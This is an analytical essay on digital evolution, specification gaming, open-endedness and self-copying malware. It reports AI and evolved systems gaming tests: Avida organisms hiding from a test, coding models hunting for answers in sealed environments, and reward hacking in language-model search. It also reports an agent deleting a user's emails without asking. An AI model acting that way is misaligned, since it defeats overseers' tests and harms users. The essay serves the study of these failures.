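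Tracking replication rates along each line of descent finally worked. While the experiment was running, the system deleted any organism that would otherwise have out-replicated its ancestors, so a lucky result in a single test no longer protected a lineage.

None of this requires an organism to have a concept of being tested. An organism's inputs can affect which of its instructions run, so a mutation may happen to make it halt when it receives the test's numbers. If those numbers rarely come up in the main environment, the mutation has almost no effect there. The mutant also passes the test, because an organism that doesn't replicate can't be replicating faster than its parent.

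The organism's descendants can then accumulate improvements, because parent and offspring both have a replication rate of zero in the test. No offspring appears faster than its parent there, however fast it replicates elsewhere. Other lineages lose each improved member as soon as it appears. If the improvements let the halting lineage leave 10% more offspring per generation than its rivals, its numbers relative to theirs grow nearly 14,000-fold in 100 generations, which is enough for the descendants of one organism to take over a typical Avida population.

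Halting does not itself benefit the organism. It spreads because offspring inherit it along with the improvements it hides from the test. Lineages that improved openly would have done just as well without the test, so Ofria's attempt to prevent improvement gave concealment its advantage, much as an imperfect removal tool does.

### When the score and the aim come apart

Ofria wanted a population that did not get faster, but his test measured speed only under particular conditions. Other stories in the collection involve a similar gap between what the researcher wanted and what the test measured.

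In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks, with simple neural networks to move their joints. He wanted creatures that could travel over land, and scored them on their average speed over ten simulated seconds. The creatures evolved to be tall and rigid and to fall over. Some somersaulted as they landed, which carried them further. A creature can fall only once, so falling would have raised its average speed much less in a longer trial. Sims solved the problem by letting the creatures settle before he began scoring their movement.

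Peter Krcah later tried to evolve jumping creatures and found that a corrected score can have its own loophole. He first scored creatures on the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, and some evolved into towers that stood still. He then scored them on how far their lowest block rose from the ground. This produced creatures with a heavy "head" on top of a long pole. They kicked the foot of the pole into the air as they toppled head first, and scored almost ten times as high as before without jumping.

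GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by evolving them, favours programs that pass more of the tests a user has written. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory gave it a program that sometimes failed to sort lists of numbers. The tests checked whether the output was in order, but not whether it contained the same numbers as the input. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because it had no items to be out of order.

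In another GenProg experiment, the researchers scored programs by how closely their output matched correct answers stored in text files. Many programs suddenly received perfect scores although they were still broken. One program had deleted the files, and the scoring procedure gave full marks when there was nothing to compare. Every program then received full marks, so the deletion gave the program responsible no advantage over the others. A single chance variant with permission to delete files was enough to ruin the measurement for the whole population, even without selection favouring deletion.

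A score can also fail because the simulated world is wrong. In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve software to control the brakes for aircraft landing on a carrier. He wanted to stop the aircraft quickly and smoothly, and the score penalised mechanical stress on the aircraft, the cable and the pilot. Solutions with nearly perfect scores appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. They applied a force too large for the computer to store, so the number rolled over to zero, as a three-digit counter goes from 999 to 000. The simulator recorded no stress in a landing that would have destroyed a real aircraft.

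The collection has further cases of both kinds:

| What the researchers wanted | What the score or set-up allowed | What evolved |
|---|---|---|
| Networks that learn which foods are poisonous | Food and poison always alternated | Networks that ignored the food and alternated between eating and not eating |
| A usable set of lenses | No limit on thickness | A design with a lens more than 20 metres thick |
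| A low-energy arrangement of carbon atoms | Several atoms could occupy one point | All the atoms in the same place |
| A good player of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board | Moves could be any distance away | A player whose distant moves made its opponents run out of memory and crash |

The tic-tac-toe player disabled other people's programs with a legal move. In the carbon project, the physicists patched their model, but evolution produced another physically impossible arrangement, and they gave up on the collaboration.

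Misleading signals can evolve even when the score measures what the researchers intended. Sara Mitri and colleagues rewarded small robots for finding food and avoiding poison, and gave each one a blue light. In some runs, robots evolved to approach blue lights as a sign of food, and competing robots evolved to switch theirs on near poison. Others still lit up when they found food, but drove behind it, where their rivals could not see the light. The robots had no concept of their rivals' beliefs. Robots that misled competitors scored higher, so a more accurate measure of success at finding food would not have removed the behaviour.

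### How much the anecdotes can establish

Researchers had little reason to submit stories about fitness functions that worked as intended, so the collection cannot show how often evolution defeats their intentions. The editors nevertheless conclude that surprise is "common, rather than a rare exception", though they also suggest surveying researchers to measure how often it occurs.

These failures could be more or less common than the stories suggest. Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, argues that researchers tend to regard them as their own mistakes. They fix the fitness function and publish the final experiment, so most failures never appear in print. The editors also warn readers about hindsight. An empty list seems an obvious loophole once someone has pointed it out, and readers may easily think a more careful researcher would have caught it.

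Another weakness is the reliance on memory. The collection cites earlier publications for the GenProg and aircraft cases, but the Avida story rests largely on Ofria's recollection, and its details vary. In Discover, he says that the organisms "stopped processing numbers" during the test, which would have made them look slow. In the later version, they stop replicating altogether. Neither account gives the number of runs or analyzes an evolved program's code. The 2026 Z80 study did include such analysis and found code that ran differently during validation, so the evidence that this can happen no longer depends on Ofria's memory.

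The harm in nearly all these cases was only wasted time. The researchers could stop a run, look at what had evolved and start again, and most of them eventually got what they wanted. The stories are therefore poor evidence of what would happen if researchers could not inspect the results or restart.

### How AI safety researchers used the stories

Lehman looked in evolutionary computation for five problems that AI safety researchers had described in 2016. One was reward hacking, in which a system raises its score without achieving the goal. The others were harmful side effects, the effort human supervision takes, accidents while a system is still learning, and situations it did not meet in training. Researchers who evolve programs knew reward hacking well but had little experience of side effects, because most simulated worlds contain nothing a robot could damage.

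They usually patch the score and try again, which also depends on such worlds. Sims could let any number of creatures fall over while he worked out what was wrong. Someone evolving a robot in an occupied office needs a fitness function whose first version does no harm. Lehman suggests having people judge the candidates directly, but notes that this is tiring and hard to scale.

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind, 2020) lists around 60 examples, compiled from existing lists and new contributions. It defines specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one example, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm turned the red block upside down instead. It was trained by reinforcement learning, in which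 a system becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned a reward. The definition concerns only the outcome, so the list can include behaviours with quite different causes.

Krakovna and colleagues also reply to the objection that simulator bugs don't matter because the real world has none. Feldt's solutions depended on a false assumption about the simulator, and designers make false assumptions about the world too. For example, someone building a traffic management system might assume that the routing software has no security flaws. Krakovna and colleagues expect more trouble as systems improve, because a better learning algorithm can find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would miss. The collection suggests that weak methods are not safe either, because a loophole is often easier to reach than the intended solution, as in the aircraft case, which took almost no evolution.

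In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned of a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well in confinement because it understands that good behaviour will get it released, and pursues its own aims once people can no longer stop it. Muehlhauser (2021), in *Treacherous turns in the wild*, reports that some people had told him this was unrealistic, and points out that it had already happened in Avida. He uses the term for any system that learns to detect when someone is testing it, hides its unwanted properties during the test and shows them afterwards. He learned of the Avida case from Carl Shulman, who came across it in a Chinese social media post.

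Ofria's organisms roughly fit that definition, if evolution counts as learning, but they don't fit Bostrom's argument, in which an AI works out in advance that behaving well will benefit it. In Avida, the test detected faster organisms until a mutation happened to hide the difference, and new test numbers exposed organisms that had evolved to respond to the old ones. An AI that could reason about tests might pass its first one, so there might be no early failures to warn anyone. The Avida case does show that a system can behave well in a test and differently afterwards without being intelligent or having anything to hide. A reader commenting on Muehlhauser's post mentioned the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which engineers deliberately built cars to do this. Observers therefore can't tell from the behaviour alone whether it came from a plan or from selection.

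In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) examine systems in which the designer doesn't score agents against a target. They distinguish what the designer hopes for, what the system selects for, and what the resulting agents pursue. With an ordinary fitness function, the designer tries to make the score reflect what he hopes for. In an open-ended world, he might hope for intelligence but select only for survival and reproduction.

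Ecoffet and colleagues use human beings as their main example. Natural selection favoured reproduction, but people pursue things that used to lead to it, such as sex, while using contraception. The researchers think much of what people value, including art and justice, exists because humans departed in this way from what selection favoured. Someone who had built the process to maximise reproduction would call that departure a loss of control. A designer who wants agents to outgrow their original incentives therefore has to accept some risk in what they will do instead.

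It is uncertain whether people can steer such processes. Breeders bred tame foxes in about 30 generations, but the cane toads that people released in Australia caused great ecological damage and did nothing about the problem they were meant to solve. Ecoffet and colleagues offer few firm recommendations. They propose an experiment in which a search must find good solutions in some categories without ever producing a good one in a forbidden category. Ofria had attempted something similar when he tried to exclude faster replication while letting evolution continue, and he needed three versions of the filter to succeed.

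### Is reward hacking in language models the same thing?

The nearest modern equivalent of GenProg is evolutionary search with a language model. The model edits a program, a scorer rates the result, and the search keeps the best programs for further editing. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, examined 600 such runs. One task was to schedule 300 transactions efficiently. The best-scoring program scheduled only three of them, yet scored about five times as high as the best program the model produced without evolution. When the researchers counted only programs that scheduled every transaction, evolution's advantage fell to 2%.

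The mechanism is similar in that an exploit arises, scores well and leaves more descendants, as the empty list did. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used the exploit, and more than a third of all candidates received the same score. Oved and colleagues also give counts, which the anecdotes lack. Three of their five scorers accepted programs that skipped most of the task, but one of the three search methods produced valid winners in all 40 scheduling runs.

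Evolution can also act on the software around a language model. *Harmony Harness* (2026) describes an evolved set-up for a coding agent that scored a perfect 100 for security on the tasks used to select it, although the code the agent wrote was not secure.

In these systems, however, a language model makes the changes using what it knows about programming, so it can try exploits that would take many coordinated mutations in Avida. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) calls reward hacking a frequent failure in experiments with Google's AlphaEvolve. It quotes a user whose program had defined a new type of list and changed what its "length" meant, which random mutation would be very unlikely to produce.

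Reinforcement learning is a looser parallel because it doesn't need a population of reproducing programs. It adjusts the numbers inside one model so that rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. Training still strengthens whatever is rewarded, even if the designer intended something else, and Ecoffet and colleagues argue that evolutionary and other forms of open-ended search share the same "abstract core". Reinforcement learning and evolution can also fail for similar reasons. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) explains that training can push a model's outputs beyond the range in which its evaluator is reliable, much as Feldt's solutions used forces that his simulator could not represent.

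There is some evidence that reinforcement learning contributes to reward hacking, and that imitation of human writing is not the whole explanation. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a test in which the language model DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6% of cases, while R1-Zero, a version with further reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. It calls the comparison suggestive, since only one family of models was compared on one test, and warns against combining such figures into a general rate.

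The parallel is weakest when a trained model is working on a task. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave coding models 20 difficult software problems in a sealed environment with the answers removed. Nearly every model looked for an existing solution at some point. The models usually began by working on the problem, and when they got stuck, they searched the project's history and then the rest of the machine. They rarely searched on easier problems. Some recognised that they were in a test environment and kept searching. Gui thinks this is a "learned shortcut" from training environments in which the answers could be found, but the experiment tested finished models, so it could not show how they had acquired it.

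If Gui is right, the habit began because training strengthened behaviour that was rewarded, much as selection did in Ofria's organisms. During a task, however, the models changed their approach after reading the output of their last command, with no selection between attempts. An Avida organism can respond to its inputs only in ways already written into its genome, and its lineage needs a new mutation to try anything else. A language model may therefore find a loophole the first time it is given a test, before its designers have seen anything fail.

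When a loophole is closed, a population that is still evolving may eventually lose the exploit through mutation or competition, because the exploit no longer gives an advantage. In contrast, the models in Gui's sealed environment kept looking for answers they could not find, and nothing in the experiment trained them to stop.

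## Measurements of whether digital evolution keeps producing novelty

Ofria needed three versions of his filter because the Avida organisms kept evolving ways past it. This kind of patching can end only if evolution stops producing new ways around the filter. Researchers can then study what has evolved, close the loopholes and contain the organisms. Otherwise, a test that catches every harmful organism today may miss those that evolve next year, which nobody can check in advance.

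A population can still do harm after it stalls, but it at least gives the people responsible for it a fixed target.

### Two ways to define open-ended evolution

Taylor (2015), in *Requirements for Open-Ended Evolution in Natural and Artificial Systems*, describes open-ended evolution as evolution in which "new, surprising, and sometimes more complex organisms continue to appear". Sixty years of experiments had convinced him that variation, inheritance and differences in reproduction are not enough to produce it. He proposed five requirements, which he considers necessary and together sufficient:

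- Individuals must be robust enough to survive until they reproduce.
- The medium they live in must allow a practically unlimited variety of individuals and interactions.
- Individuals must be able to produce offspring more complex than themselves, as von Neumann's design could.
- Mutations must often lead from one viable individual to another that is about as fit or fitter. Avida populations rewarded only for EQU had few such paths towards it.
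- Something must keep driving evolution, usually neighbours that are evolving too and so keep changing what counts as fit.

Meeting one requirement can make another harder to meet. Taylor thinks the write protection in Tierra and Avida allowed evolution to continue for so long because it makes reproduction robust. But it also limits how programs can affect each other, which weakens the pressure on them to keep evolving.

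Taylor's list helps someone design a world but doesn't tell them whether the world has succeeded. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, start from what an observer sees. A system produces a series of artifacts, which could be organisms, programs or designs. The observer studies the first t of them and tries to predict artifact number T. If ℓ(t, T) is the expected error of that prediction, the system is open-ended for this observer when it meets two conditions:

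- **Novelty:** for every t and every later T, there is a still later T′ with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T).
- **Learnability:** if t < t′ < T, then ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T).

The novelty condition requires that later artifacts eventually become harder to predict for an observer who stops watching, and the learnability condition requires that an observer who watches for longer predicts better. A television showing random static fails the novelty condition, because once the observer has learned the statistics of the static, nothing later is harder to predict. A television that keeps switching to unrelated kinds of static fails the learnability condition, because learning the earlier channels doesn't help the observer predict the next one.

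A system can meet one definition and not the other. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, a program that improved at the board game Go by playing against itself, as open-ended because it kept finding strategies that experts found surprising and could learn from. But AlphaGo has no population of reproducing organisms, and it can produce only moves in a game. Their definition also depends on who is watching. A series of new aircraft designs might be open-ended for an engineering student but not for a mouse, which can't learn from them, or for an alien that already knows everything about aircraft.

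### Counting what persists

Neither definition comes with an easy measurement. The best-known attempt at one began with Bedau and Packard (1992), in *Measurement of Evolutionary Activity, Teleology, and Life*. Their idea was to look for innovations that make a difference, on the assumption that useful ones last. In the version that Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, applied, every distinct genome has a counter, which goes up by one for each time step in which the genome exists. A small invented population might look like this after ten steps:

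| Genome | Steps in which it existed | Counter at step 10 |
|---|---|---|
| P | 1–10 | 10 |
| Q | 1–4 | Extinct |
| R | 6–10 | 5 |
| S | 8–10 | 3 |

Three genomes remain, so the diversity is 3. Their counters add up to 18, which gives a mean activity of 6. A third statistic, new activity, includes only genomes whose counters fall in a narrow band, just high enough to suggest that the genome has lasted because it is useful. If the band runs from 4 to 6, only R is in it, and the new activity is R's counter divided by the diversity, 5 / 3, or about 1.7.

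Genomes can also last by luck. To estimate how much luck contributes, Bedau and colleagues gave each run a "neutral shadow" with the same mutation rate and the same timing of births and deaths. In the shadow, chance determines which organisms reproduce and die, so no genome survives there because it is better than the others. The band for new activity lies around the counter value that is equally likely in the real run and the shadow. The researchers also subtract the shadow's mean activity from the real run's. If the invented population's shadow had a mean activity of 4, only 2 of the population's 6 units would count as evidence of adaptation.

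They sorted evolving systems into three classes. In class 1, the real run does no better than its shadow. In class 2, useful innovations keep appearing, but diversity and mean activity stay within bounds. In class 3, innovations keep appearing and diversity grows without limit.

The researchers then examined Echo, a world designed by the computer scientist John Holland in which agents gather resources, fight, trade and mate. They varied its mutation rate, how often agents interacted and the amount of resources agents used to stay alive. Echo was in class 1 when mutation was very rare or nearly certain and in class 2 under some intermediate conditions, but it never reached class 3. Two collections of fossil data, one covering 7,111 families of organisms and the other 3,358 families of marine animals, were both in class 3. Bedau and colleagues suspected that no artificial system of the time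 was in class 3.

The fossil and digital results are less comparable than they look. Fossils have no neutral shadow, so the researchers assumed that any family which left fossils was well adapted. Recent rocks also preserve more fossils than old ones, which would make diversity seem to grow even if it hadn't. "Without limit" here means that diversity keeps growing at least roughly in proportion to time, so a world whose diversity grew only logarithmically would count as bounded even if it never stopped producing new types. No finite run can show whether diversity would keep growing this way forever.

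Later results also depended on how researchers applied the statistics. In *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics*, Standish used a scheme with a fourth class for the living world. Ecolab, his simple model of an evolving ecology, moved between the first three classes as he changed the mutation rate. In 2006 Alastair Channon reported "unbounded evolutionary dynamics" in Geb, a world of agents controlled by neural networks. Taylor, who cites that work, still wrote in 2015 that no artificial world had stayed interesting enough to make its researcher unwilling to switch it off.

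A more basic weakness for anyone worried about safety is that the researcher has to decide in advance what to count, so the statistics may miss a new kind of thing. Bedau and colleagues acknowledge this but expect major innovations to affect the counts indirectly. The counters also measure persistence, which a harmless genome can have as easily as a harmful one.

### The burst and the plateau

Most digital worlds produce a burst of new forms and then stop producing anything qualitatively new. Coreworld stalled, and Tierra spent long periods with little change. Such conclusions are often the judgement of people who watched the runs, and Taylor and colleagues concede that the field has no satisfactory criteria for success.

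Learning systems with much larger budgets have levelled off too. AdA, an agent DeepMind trained on a space of 25 billion possible tasks in a simulated 3D world, kept gaining abilities for about a month before novelty began to decline. POET breeds obstacle courses along with the agents that cross them. Hughes and colleagues expect it to stall once its agents can cross every kind of terrain its settings allow. They call such systems finitely open-ended, meaning open-ended up to some time horizon.

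One proposed cause is that the worlds are too simple. Organisms on Earth evolved eyes and limbs, which gave them new ways of sensing and affecting their surroundings. An Avida organism can evolve a new calculation but not a new sense. *TerraLingua* (2026), which describes a world of language-model agents, similarly attributes the problem to the "thin" settings of older artificial life, which leave little for organisms to build on.

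Another possible explanation is that designers fix how organisms can interact. Taylor thinks many artificial systems lack the dense ecological connections through which living things keep changing each other's circumstances. In Tierra, programs also can't evolve the simulated processor that interprets their instructions.

Limited resources may also matter. AdA could handle a wider range of tasks when its designers enlarged either its neural network or its set of tasks, so both had limited it. This evidence is stronger than the evidence for most of the other explanations, because the designers changed the suspected cause and saw an effect. Living organisms may face similar limits. Bedau and colleagues suggest that bacteria in a laboratory vessel might stay in class 2 because they have too little space and time.

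Most of these explanations imply that designers could get past the plateau by giving organisms a richer world, more ways to act on it and more resources. Someone trying to contain the organisms would want to restrict the same things.

### A language model that writes Core War programs

*Digital Red Queen* replaced random mutation with a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, which received a short manual for the language of Core War and a program to improve. In each round, the search evolved a new program to outlast the unchanged champions of all earlier rounds. Within a round, it sorted programs into many types by how much memory they used and how many processes they started, and kept the best of each type so that one early success could not crowd out everything else.

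For comparison, the researchers first evolved programs against one fixed opponent at a time, using 294 programs written by people as the opponents. Together, the evolved programs beat or tied 96.3% of these opponents, but each one alone beat or tied only 27.9% on average. Most had specialized in beating a particular opponent.

The main experiment had 96 runs, each starting from a different human-written program. The researchers tested the champions against 317 human-written programs not used in the search. They defined a champion's generality as the share of these programs it beat or tied, and treated its 317 scores as a description of its behaviour.

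Generality rose over the rounds. The champions' behaviour changed less from one round to the next, and champions from separate runs came to behave more alike, although their code remained just as varied. Part of the slowdown comes from the design, because an eleventh opponent changes the competition less than a second one does, but this does not explain why separate runs converged. The convergence was weak and visible only in the statistics of many runs. According to the researchers' fitted curve, behaviour would take an exponentially large number of rounds to converge completely.

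So the language model helped produce stronger programs, but they were converging on a common all-round strategy, nearly the opposite of an endless variety of new ones. The plateau has moved to a higher level of play. The experiment could not show whether the plateau would persist if the old champions also kept evolving, which the researchers suggest testing.

If self-copying software on real computers evolved in the same way, a removal tool that looked for particular code would keep failing, and it would be easier to detect the software by its behaviour. But Core War is very different from a real network, and nothing in the experiment rewarded programs for disguising what they did.

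### Language-model agents that leave notes

In *TerraLingua*, the inhabitants are agents run by language models. Each run began with 20 agents on a 50-by-50 grid. An agent could move, eat, send messages, give or take energy, and reproduce. It died when it ran out of energy or after 100 time steps. Agents could also leave written notes, which later agents could read, edit or destroy. The language model never changed, so anything that built up over generations had to do so mainly in the notes.

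The researchers ran eight versions of the world five times each, for at most 3,000 steps. Afterwards, a second language model scored every note from 0 to 5 for novelty compared with all earlier notes in the run, and another inferred which earlier notes each note drew on. These models had no influence on the runs, so agents could not learn to tailor their notes to them.

In the standard version, populations lasted 1,671 steps on average. Most notes scored zero for novelty, and only about 0.4% scored above 3. But the longest chains in which one note drew on another averaged 175 notes, compared with 51 when agents could write notes but not read them. In one run, greetings and offers of help led to shared projects and then to a detailed plan for sharing energy. When agents could reuse notes, the complexity of the text, measured by such features as rare words and nested grammar, either kept growing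 or levelled off at a higher value. When they could not, it stayed flat or soon levelled off.

*TerraLingua* concludes that its world supports open-ended cultural evolution. The comparison with unreadable notes is good evidence that reuse matters, but it is not a substitute for a neutral shadow, in which agents would pick notes to copy at random. Those agents might also produce long chains, and the experiment does not show how long.

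Novelty scores are also hard to compare over time. A note reading "Hello, I'm alive!" scored 5 at step 0, when there was nothing to compare it with. Scoring early notes this way favours short runs. The version with plentiful food, where populations lasted only 419 steps on average, had about five times the standard version's share of notes in the highest band. But run length can't be the whole explanation, because a version that urged agents to be creative collapsed after 108 steps on average and its share was no larger than the standard version's.

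It is also unclear how much the population invented. The agents wrote manifestos and rules for sharing resources, but their model had learned from human writing, which contains plenty of both. Hughes and colleagues argue that a model trained on a fixed body of data will eventually stop surprising an observer who has learned what the data contains. They allow that it might become open-ended if something outside it tested its new combinations of ideas. Survival on the grid provides such a test for plans to find food, but hardly for the manifestos.

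Readable notes therefore seem to have raised the plateau, but no run lasted long enough to show that they removed it, because every population died out or reached the 3,000-step limit.

### Whether open-endedness makes a system unpredictable

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, argue that open-ended systems are inherently unpredictable and that safety research must come before their wide deployment. Their position paper, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, defines open-endedness by novelty and learnability. Under this definition, an observer whose knowledge stops at time t will always face later artifacts that are harder to predict. One artifact may therefore look acceptably safe when a later one is not, so a single test before deployment cannot establish that all later artifacts are safe.

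The first step is valid but nearly restates the definition. Sheth and colleagues assume that a larger prediction error means a lower predicted probability, then rewrite the novelty condition in terms of probability. The result applies to a real system only if it meets that condition, and so far there is evidence only of systems that meet it for a while.

Novelty also concerns an observer who has stopped learning, so the definition doesn't determine whether continuous monitoring would work. Suppose the error is ℓ(t, T) = T − t, which satisfies both conditions. Someone who stopped watching after artifact 10 has an error of 10 on artifact 20 and 90 on artifact 100, while someone who has seen every artifact but the latest always has an error of 1. If the error is instead 2T − t, which also satisfies both conditions, the up-to-date observer has an error of 21 on artifact 20 and 101 on artifact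 100, and the error keeps growing however closely they watch.

Some properties of a system may also stay predictable when its individual products do not. Ecoffet and colleagues raised this possibility in 2020, while noting that biologists disagree about how differently evolution would turn out if it ran again. *Digital Red Queen* offers some support, because a simple statistical model given only the code of Core War programs explained 46% of the variation in their generality, even though small changes to a program can completely alter a battle.

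A system can produce novelty without causing harm. AlphaGo's next strategy may astonish a professional player, but it will still consist of moves on a board. AlphaGo is therefore a counterexample to the claim by Sheth and colleagues that speed, novelty and safety form an "impossible triangle", in which improving any two must worsen the third. They offer no proof, and they accept that games can tolerate freer exploration than medicine or robotics. Their claim is more plausible for agents that can act on the world in many ways, because nobody can list in advance everything such an agent might do.

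Their main example of unpredictability is an agent that began deleting a user's emails. It had been told to ask first, but lost that instruction when its software condensed its working memory. The failure was serious, and the user could not stop the agent remotely, but it was carrying out an ordinary task without that instruction, not producing endless novelty. Their reports of agents that rewrite their own instructions are more relevant, since a test of the old instructions may not apply to the new ones.

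The definition also leaves out systems whose products have become too complex for people to learn from. These ought to cause concern, because the added complexity would not make them any safer. Hughes and colleagues point out that such systems are no longer open-ended for human observers, and therefore want designers to build systems that help people keep up. Sheth and colleagues suggest limiting how much each artifact may differ from the last, which would slow discovery but give the people checking the artifacts more time to understand them.

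## Copying programs outside the laboratory

Tierra, Avida and the other digital worlds ran on computers that their researchers could switch off. Computer viruses and worms run on other people's computers, but programmers have written nearly all the changes to them.

### Creeper and the Morris worm

In 1971 Bob Thomas of the technology company BBN wrote Creeper, a program that moved between large computers on the ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet. His colleague Ray Tomlinson then wrote a version that copied itself instead of just moving. On each machine, Creeper printed "I'm the creeper: catch me if you can" and did nothing else. It could have reached 28 machines at most, and their operators were collaborators in the project. In 1972 Tomlinson wrote Reaper, which moved across the network deleting Creeper.

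The worm that Robert Morris, a student at Cornell, released in November 1988 had no such limits. According to Spafford's *Computer Viruses as Artificial Life* (1994), it spread out of control to thousands of machines, clogging them and the networks between them. Farmer and Belin's *Artificial Life: The Coming Evolution* (1990) reports that it brought computing to a standstill at many major universities and national laboratories. The worm did this damage by making too many copies of itself, which takes no intelligence.

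A worm runs by itself and travels over a network, whereas a virus adds its code to other programs and runs when they do. The first significant virus for the MS-DOS operating system appeared in January 1986, and seven years later there were several thousand viruses. Spafford estimates that the number of infected systems was roughly doubling each year, and puts the damage at millions of dollars. Some viruses were written to erase files or whole disks, but he attributes most of the damage to bugs and to interactions that the programmers had not foreseen.

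Viruses were also hard to get rid of. Spafford thought that even if everyone stopped writing them, the several hundred already well established would go on spreading for years from infected machines and old disks. Software can therefore be costly and persistent without adapting.

### Why viruses copy but hardly evolve

Spafford checked computer viruses against Farmer and Belin's list of properties associated with life. Viruses store a description of themselves and respond to their surroundings. He was less sure that they reproduce themselves, because the computer does the copying, and nobody would say that the blueprints for a photocopier reproduce. He concluded that viruses are not alive. He also found that no virus could evolve, which is the property on the list that matters most for safety.

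A programmer wrote every step in the history of viruses, usually to make the virus harder to find, although the sequence can look like evolution. The simplest viruses only copied themselves. More sophisticated ones marked infected files to avoid infecting them twice, hid from scanners, or changed their appearance with every copy. One virus searched for another and overwrote it. In Tierra, by contrast, a similar series of attacks and defences arose from random errors.

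Random errors are much more destructive in ordinary software than in digital worlds built for evolution. *Darwin Inside the Machines* (Iliopoulos, Ször and Adami, 2011) estimates that between several per cent and tens of per cent of mutations leave a working program in those worlds, compared with a fraction of one per cent in the machine code of ordinary PCs. If each change is independent of the others, about one program in 3,100 still works after five random changes when 20% of changes are survivable, and about one in 31 trillion when only 0.2% are.

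One reason is the number of possible instructions. Tierra has 32, while Ray points out that a processor with 32-bit instructions effectively has 2^32, or over four billion, because a mutation can alter the numbers inside an instruction as well as its operation. Another reason is that an ordinary operating system often stops a program when it reaches an instruction that makes no sense. In *How I created life in a virtual universe* (Ray, 1993), the first requirement for an evolvable machine is that it should skip such an instruction and go on to the next.

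Spafford gave a different reason, which was that he thought a virus that could evolve would have to be far larger than most of the programs it infected, and probably larger than the operating system. This may be true of a virus that carries its own machinery for inventing improvements. But Tierra's ancestor had only 80 instructions and no such machinery, because its environment introduced the errors. It did need a language in which a program could still work after some errors.

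### Variation that nobody wrote

Some viruses change their appearance but still do exactly the same things. Iliopoulos and colleagues call this "cryptic variation" and argue that it cannot lead to differences in reproductive success. That claim is too strong if a scanner is looking for particular code, since a copy that looks different may survive when the others don't. However, many of these viruses generate a new disguise for each copy, so a disguise that works is not inherited and selection cannot build on it.

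Selection can still act on variants that people write. Smith (2014), in *Malware "Ecology" Viewed as Ecological Succession*, compares 25 years of malicious software (malware) to the way one community of plants and animals replaces another. He argues that changes in computing, competition between malware and the response of antivirus software favoured different types at different times. People supplied the variation, and the computing environment helped determine what spread. Malware as a whole could therefore adapt to new defences as long as people kept writing more of it, even though no single program could adapt. Over 700,000 new malicious programs appeared in 2007 alone, and as far as Iliopoulos and colleagues knew, people had engineered all of them.

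They do describe a few variants that arose by accident. In one case, random corruption altered part of a Windows virus that it did not need for copying. The altered virus still copied itself, and most scanners missed it. In another, a bug in Microsoft Word corrupted macro viruses, which are written in the language used to automate tasks in documents, and produced thousands of variants. Many kept working because the original viruses contained instructions to continue after an error, much as Ray had designed his simulated processor to do.

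Viruses have also mixed their code by accident. When two macro viruses infected the same document, their code sometimes merged. Spafford mentions two strains of a Macintosh virus that combined to form infections unlike either parent, though most of the offspring could not reproduce.

The corrupted viruses are the closest documented case of variation that arose and was open to selection without human help. They plausibly meet Lewontin's conditions, since the variants differed, their copies could inherit the differences, and a variant that scanners missed was more likely to leave copies. But Iliopoulos and colleagues don't report how far any variant spread compared with the original. They also don't describe a second accidental change that improved on the first, and complex adaptations depend on such improvements accumulating. In 2011 they wrote that self-evolving malware had "yet to appear",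 apart from a hint of it and some failed attempts.

They nevertheless thought it was feasible. They proposed that a program could vary by combining larger pieces of code that already worked, which would break it less often than changing single instructions. They also pointed to a laboratory population of bacteria that evolved to feed on citrate after about 31,500 generations, and argued that malware could go through that many generations in weeks. Doing so in three weeks would require a new generation roughly every minute. Speed might not be enough, since Avida's populations never evolved EQU without rewards for simpler functions.

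The proposal is theoretical, and the paper does not measure how often such combinations would work. It also acknowledges that evolution might mostly produce harmless forms, and that evolving malware might share features that defenders could learn to detect.

### How artificial life researchers treated the risk

Ray's original plan was riskier than Tierra. Levy reports that Ray intended to let programs evolve in the memory of a real, isolated PC. He would label it "containment facility" and put metal bars over the disk drive and the serial port. Someone could still have moved the programs to another computer through carelessness or sabotage. When Ray visited Los Alamos in October 1989, Langton and the physicist Doyne Farmer suggested that he simulate a computer instead, so that the programs could not run anywhere else.

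Ray took their advice. In his paper on Tierra, he calls the threat of evolving viruses and worms the "most urgent" reason for using a virtual machine. *Living Together* (Ray, 1995) calls it "highly unlikely" that evolving programs could spread across ordinary networks and adapt to people's attempts to remove them, because ordinary machine code is probably too brittle. It also notes that nobody had tested this. Ray still wanted to confine all such programs, at least until people understood what they could do. He also wanted to restrict the devices connected to them, because a program that cannot leave its machine may still do harm through equipment it controls.

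Spafford reached a similar conclusion from studying real computer viruses. Some had begun as harmless experiments that "got away", and he compared experimenting with computer viruses to experimenting with smallpox or anthrax. One of his suggestions was to do the research on specially built systems so different from ordinary computers that a virus could not work outside them.

Farmer and his co-author Alletta Belin expected artificial organisms that could reproduce and evolve to appear within 50 to 100 years, and thought this would be the most significant event since the emergence of human beings. They wrote that the viruses of 1990 did not evolve naturally, but that someone would probably create one that did as computers became more common, complex and interconnected. They found the possible military uses particularly frightening, because people might be unable to dismantle self-reproducing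 war machines even if everyone agreed to do so.

Farmer and Belin did not want researchers to abandon the field. They described artificial life as potentially humanity's most beautiful creation and expected economic pressure to bring it about whether or not scientists studied it. They also wrote that all responsible researchers already kept their programs contained.

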